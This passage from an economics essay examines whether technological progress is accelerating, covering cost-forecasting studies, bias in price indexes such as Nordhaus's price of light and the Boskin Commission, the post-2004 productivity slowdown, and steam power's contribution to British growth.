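A trend that fits the past may still forecast badly. Farmer and Lafond tested how well Moore's law forecasts the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and beer. For each possible date in the past, they measured the average rate of cost decline over the previous five yearly changes and projected it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

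They treat cost as a random walk around a trend, so a surprise in one year shifts the whole future path. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is

K × √(h + h²/n)

where K is the usual size of a yearly surprise, h is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes in the estimate. The first term under the root comes from surprises still to come, and the second from misjudging the trend. With K at 0.1 and n at 5, a forecast is typically off by about 12% after one year, by a factor of 1.7 after ten years and by a factor of 2.7 after twenty. The real errors were larger. Their average square was about twice what this formula predicts, probably because good years tend to follow good years. A version that allows for such runs matched the errors well.

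Two of Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that improvement has not been accelerating. First, forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail, and by about as much as one would expect if each technology's rate of improvement were constant. If rates had been rising steadily, the older data would have skewed the forecasts. Second, at horizons beyond about eleven years, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, whereas with accelerating improvement they would have fallen faster than predicted. The evidence is limited because many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, too short a time to reveal a gradual change. However, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method, from expert judgement to Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to predict slower cost reductions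 than occurred.

Wright's law uses more information than Moore's law but forecasts only slightly better. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas and found these two roughly tied for the most accurate. Lafond and colleagues later compared the two on 51 technologies and favored Wright's law by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production, yet its advantage was still small. Total production is a running sum, which smooths out good and bad years, and in most industries it grows so steadily that it adds little information beyond the date.

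### How fast other technologies improve

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several colleagues measured performance in 28 fields of technology over decades. According to Benson and Magee's summary in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), performance improved by 3.1% to 65% a year, depending on the field, and each field's rate was roughly constant over time. These are logarithmic rates, so performance doubled in about 22 years in the slowest field and in 13 months in the fastest.

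Basnet and Magee, in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), argue that growth is exponential because inventors combine existing ideas, and each success adds to the stock available for the next combination. Fields differ in how easily a new idea fits into a product. When a product's parts interact strongly, improving one often disrupts the others. This problem is greatest in devices that carry power, because they must deal with heat and their parts must match one another. Devices that process information are easier to divide into independent modules. Fields also differ in how size affects performance. A smaller transistor is faster, cheaper and uses less power, and few other products improve in so many ways when made smaller.

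Few fields have measured rates of improvement, so in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate the others. They sorted five million American patents from 1976–2015 into 1,757 fields, which cover 97% of the total. They then calculated how central each field's patents were in the citation network, meaning how often the patents lay on paths linking earlier inventions to later ones. In 30 fields with measured rates, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate, and the researchers used that relationship to estimate rates in the remaining fields.

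The average estimate is 19% a year, but a minority of very fast fields raises it. More than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 of the 1,757 improve faster than the study's estimate of 36.5% for computer chips. The slowest field, at 1.9%, is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment. The twenty fastest all depend on software, led by network management at 228.8%. Fields with more patents improved barely faster than others, which counts against the idea that research effort within a field determines how fast it improves.

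The highest estimates are the most doubtful. A rate of 228.8% would mean that performance at least triples every year, while none of the measured technologies improved by more than 65% a year. The method also estimates that internal combustion engines improve by 14% a year, many times the long-run growth of engine efficiency, but it does not specify which measure of performance is improving. Because it assigns each field one constant rate, it cannot detect acceleration within a field.

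Singh and colleagues also argue that S-curves are mostly short stretches of a noisy exponential and disappear in longer records. That may be true of measures with no nearby limit, such as computing per dollar, but it cannot be true of engine efficiency, which has a fixed upper limit.

### Constant rates and faster newcomers

Technology as a whole can accelerate even if no single technology does. Suppose an old method has a performance of 100 and improves by 3% a year, while a new one starts at 1 and improves by 30%. The new method overtakes the old after about 20 years. The best available method then improves by 30% a year instead of 3%, although neither method's own rate has changed. Benson and Magee studied a real case, in which sending music over the internet overtook posting compact discs in the amount of music delivered per dollar. Computing's rate of improvement jumped in the same way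 in the 1940s, when electronics replaced gears and levers.

A long run of such takeovers, each by a technology that improves faster than the last, would make progress superexponential. So it matters whether newer technologies tend to improve faster. Software and DNA sequencing suggest that they do. The cost of sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year in Farmer and Lafond's 13 years of data. But other young fields improve slowly. Singh and colleagues estimate that the use of enzymes to make, detect and copy biological molecules improves by 5.6% a year, compared with 7.3% for packaging. Nuclear and solar power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. The price of solar panels has since fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of American nuclear electricity has risen two- or threefold.

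The new technologies that are improving quickly are mostly in information processing. The economy as a whole need not improve as quickly, because computers, software and office equipment made up only 2.3% of American capital even in 2000.

### Technologies that left no record

All these comparisons cover only technologies that someone thought worth tracking. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series, which they and others had gathered mainly on the basis of availability. They dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable in a study of how improving technologies behave, but it makes the results weak evidence of how often technologies improve. The inflation-adjusted price of coal, for example, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend.

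Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their data, most of which come from earlier studies of falling costs. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, at the end of a long boom in the industry. Products that failed early are missing because a technology that never reached the market has no price history.

This selection exaggerates the typical rate of improvement, and it may also create a false impression of acceleration. People usually compile data on a recent technology only if it is improving quickly, whereas they have data on older ones such as aluminium and milk because these have been in use for generations. Comparing the two groups would make newer technologies seem to improve faster even if the true mix of fast and slow had never changed. Patent data avoid part of the problem, since inventors also patent ideas that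 fail. But the equation used to estimate improvement rates from patents is based on 30 technologies with good performance records, so it may overstate progress in fields without such records.

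## The price of light and the errors in measures of real output

Engines and computers have physical measures of performance, but an economy also produces haircuts, houses and films, which have no common unit except money. Economists therefore rely on real output, such as GDP corrected for changes in prices. Errors in that correction could hide an acceleration in technology or create the appearance of one.

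### How statisticians turn money into quantities

A price index tracks the cost of a set of purchases over time. Suppose spending rises from $100 billion to $150 billion while the index rises from 100 to 120. Real output has then grown by 25%, because 1.5/1.2 is 1.25. If prices had really risen by only 10%, it would have grown by 36%. For small rates,

real growth ≈ growth in spending − inflation

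so each percentage point of overstated inflation takes about a point off measured growth.

The method works well for bananas, which hardly change from year to year, but badly for products that improve. If a shop replaces a $10 lamp with a $10 lamp that is twice as bright, the price of a lamp is the same but the price of light has halved. Statisticians try to correct for this through quality adjustment. In one common form, hedonic regression, they compare many models of a product to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory. They then subtract the value of any added features from the price of a new model. The adjustment still misses improvements that are not on their list of features.

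A new product has no earlier price to compare with its current one. Statisticians should in principle estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it and count the drop from there to the actual price, but they have often added new products late and ignored this drop. The American consumer price index (CPI) left out refrigerators until 1934, when 40% of households already owned a mechanical one, according to Costa (2001). The economist Robert Gordon recalls in *The Boskin Commission Report* (2006) that video recorders and mobile phones entered the index a decade or more after they had spread. By then their prices had fallen by at least 80%.

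### Nordhaus's price of light

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), William Nordhaus, whose computing series appeared in the previous section, used light to study how large such errors could become. He chose light because the service itself has never changed. A lumen, the standard unit of visible light output, measures the same amount of light from a Babylonian lamp as from a modern bulb. An ordinary 100-watt filament bulb emits about 1,600 lumens, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about 38 minutes.

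Nordhaus first estimated how much light each kind of lamp gives per unit of energy. An 1883 electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt, a 1990 filament bulb gave 14.2 and a 1992 compact fluorescent lamp gave 68.3, according to Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now*. Dividing 1,000 by each figure gives the watt-hours needed for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which is 385 for the 1883 bulb and 15 for the fluorescent lamp. Multiplying that energy by its price gives the cost of the light. Nordhaus repeated the calculation for earlier lamps and fuels, joined the results into one series and compared it with a conventional price index for light.

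The conventional index overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Over the 192 years to 1992, the lower figure implies a bias of 3.6% a year, since 900^(1/192) is about 1.036. The higher figure implies 3.9%.

A switch between fuels shows how an index can go so wrong. Fouquet (2011) reports in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* that in 1930 electricity cost British users five times as much as gas per unit of energy, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light was half the price of gaslight. For a household that switched, an index of energy prices would show a fivefold rise instead of this halving, and an index that followed gas up to the switch and electricity after it would show no change at that point.

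Nordhaus also expressed the price of light in hours of work, which avoids price indexes altogether.

| Date | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours | Yearly growth in light per hour of work since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Paleolithic | 58 hours | – |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | close to zero |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours (13 minutes) | 3.3% |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours (0.4 seconds) | 8.5% |

The rate for the twentieth century depends on which lamp is used. The last row assumes a compact fluorescent, although many homes still used filament bulbs, which needed almost five times as much electricity for the same light. With a filament bulb, growth after 1900 drops to 6.7% a year. Both rates also include the effect of the general rise in wages, which reduced the hours of work needed to buy anything.

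A typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *the light side of economic growth* (2018). At those shares, a bias of 3.75% a year in the price of light would add about 0.15 percentage points to the bias of the whole index in 1800, and less than 0.04 in the 1990s. The study shows how badly an index can fail, but the error for the whole economy depends on everything else people buy.

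### British light, heat and transport

The economist Roger Fouquet has extended the method to other services and further back in time. Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) gives his series from 1300 to 2023. The series weights candles, oil, gas and electric light by how much people used each, so it tracks the average price of lighting instead of the price of light from the best lamp. Between 1300 and 2000 the price fell almost 12,000-fold. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes about a tenfold fall to cheaper energy and the rest, nearly 1,400-fold, to better lamps.

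A million lumen-hours cost £250 in 1900, £15 in 1950 and £2 in 2000, all in the money of 2000. The amount of light a pound could buy grew by 5.8% a year in the first half of the century and 4.1% in the second. *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) puts the price in 2000 at less than a three-thousandth of its level in 1800, which implies growth of about 3% a year between 1800 and 1900. Progress in lighting thus accelerated until the middle of the twentieth century and then slowed. These prices are adjusted for general inflation, so a price index that overstates inflation would exaggerate the growth in every period.

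No other service that Fouquet studied improved nearly as much. The table gives his figures for 1700–2000, with growth rates worked out from them.

| Service | Fall in price of energy | Fall in price of service | Yearly growth in service per pound | Part missed by pricing energy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1.1-fold | 5.1-fold | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Power | 12.5-fold | 16.1-fold | 0.9% | 0.1 points |
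| Freight transport | 3.0-fold | 20.1-fold | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| Passenger transport | 2.9-fold | 11.7-fold | 0.8% | 0.5 points |
| Light | 9.0-fold | 5,830-fold | 2.9% | 2.2 points |

For heating, Fouquet divides the price of fuel by the share of its heat that reaches the room. A tonne of coal cost £145 in the eighteenth century and a fireplace delivered about 10% of its heat, so a tonne's worth of useful heat cost £1,450. By the 1950s coal cost £100 and fireplaces delivered nearly 30%, so the price of the same useful heat had fallen by more than three-quarters.

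Even a price per unit of heat leaves out some improvements. Between 1950 and 1970 the price of heating rose by about half as households switched from coal to gas and electricity, partly because of the Clean Air Act of 1956. They were paying for cleaner homes and cities, but the series includes only the higher price.

### Why a constant bias cannot hide an acceleration

Errors of this kind have led some people to suspect that official statistics conceal an acceleration. The suspicion confuses the size of the error with its trend. If bias is the amount by which an index overstates inflation each year, then

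true growth ≈ measured growth + bias

Suppose measured growth is 2% a year in two successive periods and understates true growth by one percentage point in both. True growth is then 3% in both periods, so it has not accelerated. A constant bias of five points would make true growth 7% in both, again with no acceleration. True growth accelerates only if the bias grows. If the bias rises from 0.5 points to 1.5, true growth rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. If the bias shrinks, true growth slows even though measured growth stays the same.

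A constant bias still has a large effect on income levels. At the official long-run growth rate of 1.7% a year, American income per person grows almost thirtyfold in 200 years. If the official rate were always one percentage point too low, true growth would be 2.7% a year and income would grow more than 200-fold. Growth would still be exponential, but income would double every 26 years instead of every 41.

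The overall bias can also rise even if the bias for each product stays the same. If inflation is overstated by three percentage points for one group of products and measured correctly for the rest, the overall bias is 0.3 points when that group makes up 10% of spending and 0.9 points when it makes up 30%. The economy's shift towards services, whose quality is hard to measure, could have raised the overall bias in this way.

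### How the bias has changed

In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, including Gordon, to examine the CPI. The group, known as the Boskin Commission after its chair, Michael Boskin, concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Missed quality improvements and new products accounted for 0.6 points. Another 0.4 came from ignoring that shoppers switch to products that have become relatively cheaper, and 0.1 from ignoring their move to discount stores.

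The commission had no money for new research, so it divided the index into 27 categories and estimated the quality bias in each from existing studies. The estimates ranged from zero in eight categories to 5.6 points a year for appliances and electronics. Critics objected that it had extended findings from some products to others, such as from television sets to electronic toys, and had paid too little attention to products that got worse. Gordon replies that assuming zero bias where no study exists is just as subjective.

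The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since improved the index. Gordon (2000) estimated that the remaining bias was about 0.65 points. Six years later he put it at 0.8, or at least 1.0 if one counts the full value of new products and longer lives. He also raised his estimate for 1995–96 to 1.2 or 1.3. The revisions show how uncertain the size of the bias is, but both of his comparisons suggest that it has fallen.

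Gordon (2015), in *Productivity, Prices, and Measurement*, checked the CPI for television sets directly against prices of similar sets in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. From 1983 to 1999 his prices fell about four percentage points a year faster than the CPI. In 1999 the Bureau began using hedonic regression for televisions, and over the next fifteen years the two series fell at similar rates.

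Gordon argues that the statistics missed even larger gains between 1870 and 1970. Electric light was brighter and safer than a kerosene lamp, and running water ended the work of carrying water in pails. Cars improved enormously and became much cheaper after 1900, but the CPI excluded them until 1935. Much of Gordon's case rests on description because few economists have estimated what such inventions were worth.

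GDP is not meant to include the value of life itself, but Nordhaus put a money value on each extra year of life and added the gains to income. By Gordon's account, this raises growth in American output per person from 2.05% to 4.2% a year in 1900–50, and from 2.1% to 3.5% in 1950–2000. The official figures show almost no difference between the two halves of the century, while the adjusted ones show a clear slowdown. The result depends on the price placed on a year of life, but it shows how a bias that changes over time can affect whether growth appears to speed up or slow down.

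The bias cannot have been as large in earlier centuries. If an index had overstated inflation by 1.1 points every year from 1600 to 2000, the total error would be about 80-fold. Official estimates already show people in 1600 as poor, and nobody could have lived on an eightieth of that amount. The title of Gordon's *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* refers to this problem, combining an argument by the economist Charles Hulten with the peasants in Pieter Bruegel's sixteenth-century paintings. At some point the bias must have been close to zero, or even negative for important products. Using more than 16,000 observations from Sears catalogues, Gordon found a negative bias for women's dresses, whose quality-adjusted prices rose much faster than the CPI recorded.

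If official statistics understated growth slightly before industrialization, heavily from 1870 to 1970 and somewhat less afterwards, then true growth accelerated as industry spread, and slowed after 1970, by more than the statistics show. The evidence for the early part of this pattern is thin, since it rests mainly on ruling out a large constant bias.

### Digital goods and the slowdown after 2004

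American productivity growth fell sharply after 2004, just as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suggested that the statistics missed the benefits of these products. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) tested this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* by replacing doubtful official prices with estimates from the research literature.

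They found that official prices for computers and related equipment had become less accurate. Between 1995 and 2004 these prices fell by 19% a year in the official series and 27% a year in the alternative one. Between 2004 and 2014 they fell by 7% and 19% a year, so the gap widened from 8 points to 12. But production had moved abroad, and computers and communications equipment made in the United States fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. An error in the price of an imported computer has almost no effect on GDP, because it changes measured investment and imports by the same amount and GDP subtracts imports.

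The next table shows growth in output per hour before and after their corrections for equipment, software and investments such as training and design.

| Period | Published growth per year | Corrected growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–95 | 1.50% | 1.80% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26% | 3.75% |
| 2004–14 | 1.44% | 1.62% |

The corrections raise growth in every period but increase the slowdown after 2004 from 1.8 percentage points to 2.1. Further adjustments for globalization, fracking, online shopping and better internet connections reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points, leaving it slightly larger than the published figure. Byrne and colleagues also found slower growth in industries with relatively good data, such as manufacturing and retail. The shift towards poorly measured industries made almost no difference.

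Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. He estimated that productivity growth in the whole economy had fallen by 0.324 percentage points a quarter, which compounds over the 43 quarters to late 2015 to about 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. The missing output would be worth $8,400 a year for every American, on top of whatever unmeasured benefits people already enjoyed in 2004.

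Most estimates of the value of the internet to its users were less than a tenth of that sum, and the largest was about a third. For digital industries to have produced all the missing output, their productivity would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years. Syverson also found similar slowdowns in more than two dozen other rich countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the importance of digital technology in each economy.

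Free services are the hardest part to value, because users mainly spend time on them, not money. Economists at Goldman Sachs, drawing on a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, estimated that free internet services added 0.75 percentage points a year to true growth in 2007–11. Gordon objects that this values an hour online at almost $28 but an hour of free television at less than $10. He gets 0.2 points by valuing an hour online at $10 and spreading the gain over the years since 1995. He thinks television probably brought a similar unmeasured gain between 1948 and 1964.

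Gordon estimates that these gains are more than offset by a reduction of about 0.6 points in other measurement bias, half from a better CPI and half from the shrinking role of American-made computers. By his figures, the total bias has fallen by 0.4 points. Even with the Goldman Sachs estimate, it would have risen by only 0.15 points, while productivity growth in his data slowed by 1.3 points. Byrne and colleagues object to counting such gains at all. They compare time spent enjoying a free website to time spent playing football with one's children, which is valuable but has never been part of GDP.

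The same arithmetic applies to free AI services, which have spread since these studies. Their unmeasured value would have to rise by about 1% of GDP every year to account for one percentage point of missing growth. A large benefit that stayed the same size would add nothing to growth. Paid AI services raise the same problem as the brighter lamp. If a subscription's price stays the same while the model behind it improves, a price index that isn't adjusted for quality will show no change, and statisticians have no unit like the lumen to measure the improvement.

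## When growth took off in Britain and how much steam contributed

Britain industrialized first, so its growth should show whether steam power brought an acceleration. Any acceleration is hard to date, because inventions affect the economy only as people adopt them and because nobody calculated GDP at the time. Every British growth rate before 1870 is a later reconstruction.

### Four possible starting dates

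The steam era could be dated from 1712, when Newcomen built his engine; 1769, when Watt patented his; 1776, when the first commercial Watt engines ran; or about 1830, when steam had caught up with water as a source of power. Almost all engines pumped water until the 1780s, according to Technics History's *The Steam Revolution* (2021), and the few that served industry mostly lifted water to turn a waterwheel. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) dates the first Watt engine in a cotton mill to 1785 and counts 308 sold to drive machinery by 1800.

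The next table gives estimates of the horsepower in use, from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). The last column also takes account of windmills.

| Year | Steam | Water | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 46% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |

The measured growth rate depends on which of these dates is used. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives five-year averages of GDP per worker at ten-year intervals from 1770. With 1770 set at 100, GDP per worker was 104.0 in 1780, 113.8 in 1800, 124.7 in 1830 and 164.1 in 1860.

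| Starting point | Nearest year in the series | Yearly growth from 1770 to that year | Yearly growth from that year to 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's patent (1769) | 1770 | – | 0.55% |
| Watt's commercial engine (1776) | 1780 | 0.39% | 0.57% |
| Expiry of the patent (1800) | 1800 | 0.43% | 0.61% |
| Wide adoption (1830) | 1830 | 0.37% | 0.92% |

Growth rises by about half if we split the series in 1780, and two and a half times if we split it in 1830. Comparing shorter periods can also give very different answers. Growth was 0.9% a year in the 1790s, slightly negative in the 1810s, 1.4% in the 1830s and 0.6% in the 1850s, so comparing only the 1790s with the 1850s would show a slowdown.

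The series starts too late to test 1712 as a starting point, and a single year that early would be a poor baseline anyway. Swings in farming drove most of the ups and downs in British output until about 1730, according to *British business cycles, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), so a growth rate measured from 1712 would depend partly on that year's harvest.

### How historians rebuild output

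The most detailed reconstruction of Britain's output covers six centuries, and a preliminary version, *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010), describes the method. For crops, it estimates how many acres farmers sowed, multiplies by the yield per acre, and subtracts the grain kept for seed or fed to working animals. A million acres of wheat yielding 20 bushels per acre, with 2.5 bushels per acre kept for seed, would add 17.5 million bushels to output. It values each product at its price in 1700, so that wheat, wool and milk can be added together without counting inflation as growth.

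The yields come from medieval manorial accounts, then from lists of the goods farmers left at death, and, from the eighteenth century on, from farm accounts. Manorial accounts mostly describe land that lords farmed themselves, so Broadberry and colleagues assume that peasants got the same yields, although one historian puts peasant yields about 11% higher. The researchers also have to assume what share of animals farmers slaughtered each year. The crop records have a gap between 1492 and 1553.

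For industry and services, historians estimate growth from whatever indicators of output survive, weighting each sector by its share of the economy. The weights matter a great deal when one industry is booming. Suppose cotton output grows by 7% a year and everything else by 1%. Total growth is 1.3% if cotton makes up 5% of the economy and 1.9% if it makes up 15%. A historian who gives cotton too much weight will find too much growth. Total growth can also really accelerate as cotton's share rises, even if neither cotton nor the rest of the economy grows any faster than before. But the industries most associated with the Industrial Revolution stayed fairly small. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851.

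Broadberry and colleagues find that GDP per person grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870. Within the later period, growth was fastest in 1780–1801 and 1830–70.

### From a sharp take-off to a gradual rise

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962) made the Industrial Revolution look much more sudden than later estimates do. By their estimates, output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, which would have raised it by 47% in thirty years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised these estimates and found growth of only 0.38% a year for 1780–1830. Newer estimates from Broadberry and colleagues give 0.43% for 1770–1800, 0.31% for 1800–30 and 0.92% for 1830–60. Broadberry (2010) notes that the new series and the Crafts–Harley series follow a similar long-run path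 but differ over shorter periods, mainly because of agriculture.

Estimates of TFP changed in the same way. The table compares older estimates by the economic historian Charles Feinstein with two sets that Crafts published in 2020. For one set, Crafts subtracted the growth of labour, capital and land from the growth of output, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. For the other, he added up the growth in real wages, profit rates and land rents, each weighted by its share of national income. With perfect data, the two sets would agree.

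| Period | Older TFP estimate | New estimate from output | New estimate from incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.2% (all years before 1800) | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| 1800–30 | 1.3% | 0.38% | 0.54% |
| 1830–60 | 0.8% (mid-century) | 0.64% | 0.83% |

The older figures show a leap around 1800 followed by a slowdown, while both newer sets rise throughout. The two newer sets differ by 0.16 points in 1800–30 and 0.19 points in 1830–60, a rough guide to the error in the data. The increase they show around 1800 is no larger than this gap, so it may not be real. The increase around 1830 is more likely to be real, because it is more than a quarter of a point in both sets.

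Growth per worker also understates how much the economy had changed by 1820. Population growth rose from 0.36% a year in 1700–70 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. Crafts estimates that, in earlier centuries, a population increase this large would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by 12%. Growth in total output rose from 1.2% a year in 1770–1800 to 1.6% in 1800–30 and 2.3% in 1830–60.

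### Productivity inferred from wages and population

A different method avoids adding up output at all. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from the idea that when land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so a larger population lowers wages unless productivity rises. Their simplest equation is

wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land / workers)^α

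where α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. To estimate α, they use the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. It sharply reduced the population, and wages rose. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. A 10% rise in population should then lower wages by about 6.5%. If wages stay level instead, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

In 1630 England had almost the same population and the same real wage as in 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, both began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade (about 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade (about 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860.

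This is compatible with rising GDP per person in the Middle Ages. Broadberry and colleagues find that some of the fastest early growth came during the Black Death, when survivors had more land each, which could raise income per person without any improvement in technology. Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series.

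Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's (2025) results for the nineteenth century depend heavily on how they treat land. The table shows growth per decade in three versions of the model from their published study, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Version of the model | From about 1600 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% (2–10%) | 19% (17–22%) |
| Capital added | 3% (1–5%) | 16% (11–20%) |
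| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 2% (1–4%) | 5% (3–8%) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version because coal and steam were making the economy less dependent on land. Draught animals need pasture and firewood needs forests, but a coal-fired engine needs very little land. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore count much of the growth after 1810 as structural change in the economy instead of a rise in productivity. Someone who regards reduced dependence on land as technological progress could reasonably prefer the higher figures, which show a much sharper acceleration.

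The data also support the first date, 1600, better than the second, 1810. The model estimates the first break, and most versions strongly support 1600, though the simplest gives only a 60% chance of a break before 1640. Bouscasse and colleagues built the 1810 break into the model as an assumption. In an earlier draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) reported growth of 3% a decade for 1600–1760 and 6% from 1770. So the study is good evidence that growth began a century before Newcomen's engine and later sped up, but it cannot show whether the increase came in 1770, 1810 or 1830.

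### Steam's direct contribution

In 1978 the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated how much poorer Britain would have been in 1800 without Watt's engine. He used a measure called the social saving:

social saving = (cost with the old method − cost with the new method) × quantity

In an example from the economic historian Tim Leunig, a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, so the social saving is $2 million. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) reports that von Tunzelmann put the saving from Watt's engine, compared with Newcomen engines, waterwheels and windmills, at about 0.1% of national income. Output per worker was then growing by that much about every three months. Replacing every stationary steam engine, including Newcomen's type, would have cost about 0.2% of national income. Von Tunzelmann relied on a count of 1,330 engines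 built in the eighteenth century, which later research raised to 2,500. Even if the higher count doubled the saving, it would still be less than half a percent of national income.

The social saving assumes that the money spent on engines would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere. Crafts's growth accounting also counts the extra output that came from installing more engines:

contribution = steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker + yearly savings from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP

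In 1850–70, income from stationary steam engines was about 1.2% of national income and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, so the added power contributed 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Cheaper steam power also saved 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, which contributed another 0.06 points a year. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways, added the two results, and published the final estimates in *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004).

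| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–50 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–70 | 0.41 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 points |

Most of the jump after 1830 came from railways, which contributed 0.16 of the 0.20 points in 1830–50. If the rate for 1850–70 also applied to the 1850s, steam contributed about 0.27 points a year in 1830–60, or 0.25 more than in 1800–30. Growth in output per worker rose by 0.61 points between those periods, so steam can account directly for about two-fifths of the acceleration.

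Cost explains much of the delay. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. High-pressure engines like those in Cornwall did not pay in textile mills until better boilers appeared in the 1840s, so the rapid progress of the best engines added almost nothing to national productivity for three decades.

Even in its best period, steam's contribution to growth looks modest compared with computing's. By the figures Crafts used, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker in 1974–90. The comparison is slightly unfair to steam, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment accounts for nearly 0.2 of the 0.68 points.

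### Indirect effects

Both methods can miss what steam made possible elsewhere. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) argues that steam often had no substitute at any price. In 1858 engineers told the market town of Bury St Edmunds that its river could not power a water supply, and a year later a steam engine of only about 8 horsepower did. London's water companies used 93 engines with a combined 10,566 horsepower by 1869, when a good waterwheel produced about 40 horsepower. Waterwheels also had to be spread out along rivers, whereas steam let factories cluster in towns, close to workers, suppliers and one another. A social saving calculation leaves out these gains because it assumes that the old method could have done the same work at a higher cost.

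Bottomley also finds that historians have undercounted engines. An official survey in 1870 listed 1,792 horsepower of steam in Suffolk, but Bottomley found nearly three times as much by searching newspapers, trade directories and manufacturers' registers. Extending the results to all of Britain and Ireland raises the estimate of steam capacity in 1870 by 60%, to 3.3 million horsepower, though this is a large extrapolation from one farming county. If engines were undercounted by the same proportion throughout 1850–70, the direct contribution of stationary engines in those years would rise from 0.12 to about 0.19 percentage points, and the total for steam would still be well under one percentage point.

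Correcting the undercount would not date steam's effect much earlier. Suffolk had only 16 known stationary engines in 1837, and its steam power then doubled every six or seven years. Crafts considers the indirect effects small before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power and canals already linked the industrial towns. Indirect effects were probably larger later in the century, when steamships lowered the cost of trade and better engines gave factories steadier power. Including them would therefore raise steam's contribution most in the period when it was already highest.

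### From invention to economic effect

A technology that spreads at a steady rate can still make economic growth accelerate, because it becomes a larger part of the economy. Stationary steam power per worker in Britain grew by 4.3% a year in 1760–1800 and by 3.9% in 1870–1910. Between those periods, the contribution to growth from installing more engines rose from 0.004 to 0.09 percentage points a year, because steam's share of national income rose from 0.1% to 2.2%.

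The date of an invention is a poor guide to when growth accelerates. British growth sped up between the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, but steam's contribution peaked about 150 years after Newcomen's engine and 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. The delay also varies by technology. It was shorter for electricity, which gave American growth its largest boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

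## Productivity since 1890: exponential, slowing or linear

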